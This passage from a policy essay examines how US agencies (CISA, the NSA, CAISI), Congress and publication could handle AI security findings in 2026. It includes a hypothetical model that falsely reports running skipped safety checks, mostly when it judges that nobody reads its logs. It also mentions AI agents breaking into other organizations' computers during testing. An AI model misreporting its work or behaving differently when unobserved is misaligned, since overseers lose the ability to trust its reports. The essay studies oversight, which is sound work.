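CISA has the most clearly defensive mission of the agencies in the table. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*, the nominee, Michael LoSapio, describes CISA as one of the few truly defensive cybersecurity agencies but is not quoted promising to ask for more money. About a third of its staff had left since Trump returned to office. The White House then announced a hiring drive, which had added more than 200 people, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA had full access to Mythos by mid-June 2026, about two months after reporters learned that the NSA was using it.

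Officials have tried to use CISA for other purposes despite its defensive mission. Salon's *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (2026) reports that early in Trump's second term, political appointees asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it, and send the results to the White House without telling the manufacturer about any flaws. Career staff feared that the White House would use the findings to dispute an election. The staff repeatedly told the appointees that the job was impossible, partly because layoffs had just removed the people who could have done it, and the appointees gave up.

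CISA has since lost some of its partners' trust. The administration declassified sensitive material that state election officials had given to the agency, and some of those officials told reporters that they would no longer share information with it. An AI company deciding whether to send CISA an embarrassing incident report would have reason to worry too.

The NSA's role in AI grew over the same period, mainly through Executive Order 14409. Individual allies have not lasted as long as either agency. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who carried out the order, lost his post that November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor came from the Pentagon.

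### Zelikow's base camp

Just before Trump returned to office, Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, joined with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny to write a plan for organizing this work. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) says the government has to evaluate two kinds of threat: hostile people and states using the most advanced models, and loss of control of a misaligned model. Most of the essay is about enemies, but few documents by people with such experience in security treat loss of control as a separate threat.

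The essay uses a climbing metaphor to argue that governments should first build a defensive "base camp", meaning enough staff, computing power and access to companies' models to judge the worst dangers for themselves and start on countermeasures. They can decide separately, and later, whether to push on to the "summit", AGI. The plan therefore suits officials who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive.

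International cooperation would have three circles. Britain and the United States, whose institutes were already testing models together, would form the core and invite other allies who could contribute, though membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would not be enough to qualify. A larger circle would include countries that supply chips and other hardware, and China could join it if it set up its own safety institute. The largest circle would share scientific findings with everyone, as Yoshua Bengio's panel does. Keeping secret defensive work within the core would give governments less reason to exclude China from ordinary discussions of safety.

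Zelikow and his co-authors were content to leave the civilian institutes in charge. They thought this might help keep political support among allies, and they warned that security agencies' habits and arms export rules would obstruct work across borders. They also pointed out that the companies employ people from many countries, who would have to believe that the work protected more than one country.

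The hardest part of the plan is that the defenders would need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and his co-authors compare this to vaccine research, which requires dangerous pathogens, and call it morally challenging but necessary. Building such models is a form of threat characterization, with the problems that biodefense had after 2001. Zelikow and his co-authors want the government to regulate the safety of this work. Regulation could reduce accidents, but a model built to show what an enemy might do would also be useful for attacking that enemy.

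The American half of the proposed core has weakened since 2024, as CAISI's public work moved away from misalignment. A country that wanted to join the small circle for help with misalignment would learn more from the UK than from the US.

### More to review, or more reviewers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, responded to the June 2026 order by asking the government to examine more AI capabilities and models. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, welcomes the order and collects colleagues' suggestions. Theo Bearman wants officials to consider models' skills in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and in automating AI research, when deciding which models to cover. He also thinks that evaluators may need more than 30 days, and that qualified outside testers should have access to models because the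 government cannot keep up alone. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to look at models that companies use only internally, and proposes a reserve of experts with existing clearances who could help in an emergency.

O'Brien's suggestion about internal models would have mattered in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during training and testing. But each new subject the NSA reviews adds to the information that only people with clearances can see.

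In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in the summer of 2026 that securitization will go ahead whatever advocates prefer. States have a long record of taking control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, he writes, and powerful AI is now one of them. They failed with encryption because it was too hard to contain, but frontier AI depends on chips, large data centers and investors that a government can reach. Officials could also use advanced AI to watch for competitors, so government control might last.

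Leicht expects government control to arrive in small steps, as alarming events prompt officials to demand too much and critics force them to give up only part of it. The June order fits this pattern, since its opponents shortened the review but did not prevent it. Secrecy makes the process harder to reverse, because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that nobody else is qualified to handle them.

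Leicht thinks opposing securitization outright will fail, so he advises advocates to spread the power it creates. He wants them to keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers, and support an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines. They should also help outside evaluators become better at testing than the NSA, so that officials have less reason to bring the work in-house. He wants Congress to pass a modest law quickly, even an imperfect one, because laws written after a shock tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did when Congress passed it weeks after the September 11 attacks. He thinks people who want faster AI could join safety advocates in this, since both have reason to distrust a security agency with sole control.

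Leicht's forecast may encourage the outcome it predicts, an objection Gideon Futerman raised to Aschenbrenner's. But Leicht's advice holds up fairly well even if his forecast is wrong, because civilian oversight and whistleblower protections would be useful with or without securitization. Later events cast more doubt on his remedies. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, as Leicht's forecast would suggest. CAISI, whose recovery Leicht had cited as proof that a competent civilian agency gets invited back, has since lost much of its independence.

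Outside evaluators also depend on the companies, which can limit their access or stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose and pay their own. Without such a body, advocates who follow Leicht's advice may shift power from the NSA to the companies.

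### Where to take a finding

Suppose an independent research group is testing a new model a month before its release. The model reports running safety checks that it skipped. It does this mostly when its context suggests that nobody will read the logs, and the researchers find no planted instruction that would explain it. Their contract with the developer allows them to tell the government and to publish.

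If they go to CAISI, they will probably meet people who understand the problem, because the center has studied agents that cheat in evaluations. It could ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards and repeat the test. It would then share the result confidentially with the developer, which would probably retrain the model. However, CAISI cannot delay a release. If the retraining only taught the model to recognize this test, the center might notice, but it publishes so little that the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

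The NSA would probably ask whether a foreign service had corrupted the training data, and it could answer that better than any other agency. If the answer was no, the finding could count as a control incident or a near miss. Companies can report these voluntarily to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center as well as to CAISI, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. How much effort the NSA then made would depend on how well the model could hack and whether the agency used it. The NSA would probably classify its analysis, so the researchers might never learn whether it had confirmed their result. If they accepted clearances to find out, they could not tell anyone else. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, some of its staff might also see uses for a model that conceals what it does.

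A congressional committee would have few staff able to repeat the test, but it could demand the developer's records and question its executives in public. It can also reveal what agencies have not disclosed. On November 19 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A hearing takes weeks or months to arrange, and the developer would probably have released the model by then. Several committees might also claim the subject. Some incoming Democratic chairs were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has members from both parties and plans to assess incidents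 quickly, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

Publishing would be the fastest way to reach everyone who might use the model. Other researchers could look for the same behavior in other models, including Chinese ones, and customers could check the logs themselves. The developer would probably dispute the result and might refuse to work with the group again. Publishing the exact test would also let developers train models to pass it, and testers would then learn very little from a pass. The researchers could avoid most of this damage by publishing what the model did, with enough examples to be convincing, while keeping some of the test questions private.

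They can use more than one route. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer first and set a date for publishing it, commonly 90 days later. With a release only a month away, the group could tell the developer and CAISI on the same day, announce that it will publish before the release, and send a copy to the staff of a committee. It could also ask the NSA about foreign tampering without delaying publication until it gets an answer. If the group sets the date before it talks to any agency, an official who wants the finding kept quiet has to ask openly for a delay. Szilard did not have this option in 1945, when his petition had to go through Groves.

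### What went with good and bad results

Openness has the best record in these cases. It allowed outsiders to challenge the bird flu experiments, and the British institute's published report on its own agents showed other testers what to avoid. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not appeal to the public in this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration is an exception: it is highly secretive but helped Anthropic build a useful classifier. Its task was narrow, and Anthropic could put the result into practice.

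The worst result, the release of EternalBlue, involved an agency that combined attack and defense. CISA's purely defensive mission protected it less than one might expect, since it lost staff while the NSA gained responsibilities. The agencies that kept or expanded their AI work were mostly those whose work the president wanted. The safest partner for advocates is therefore also one of the weakest, which gives them a reason to build ties with Congress, since it can restore an agency's budget. In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the cuts at CISA (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). Such oversight also has limits, as GAO's 2009 warnings about biological laboratories had led to little change by 2014.

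Eight partners are far too few to separate these five features, which would give 32 combinations even if each had only two possible values. The troubles at CAISI and CISA also came under the same president, so they are closer to one case than two. Secretive agencies' failures tend to become public through leaks, while their successes may stay classified for decades. If the NSA had privately persuaded a company to fix a deceptive model in 2025, its actual record would be better than the one shown here.
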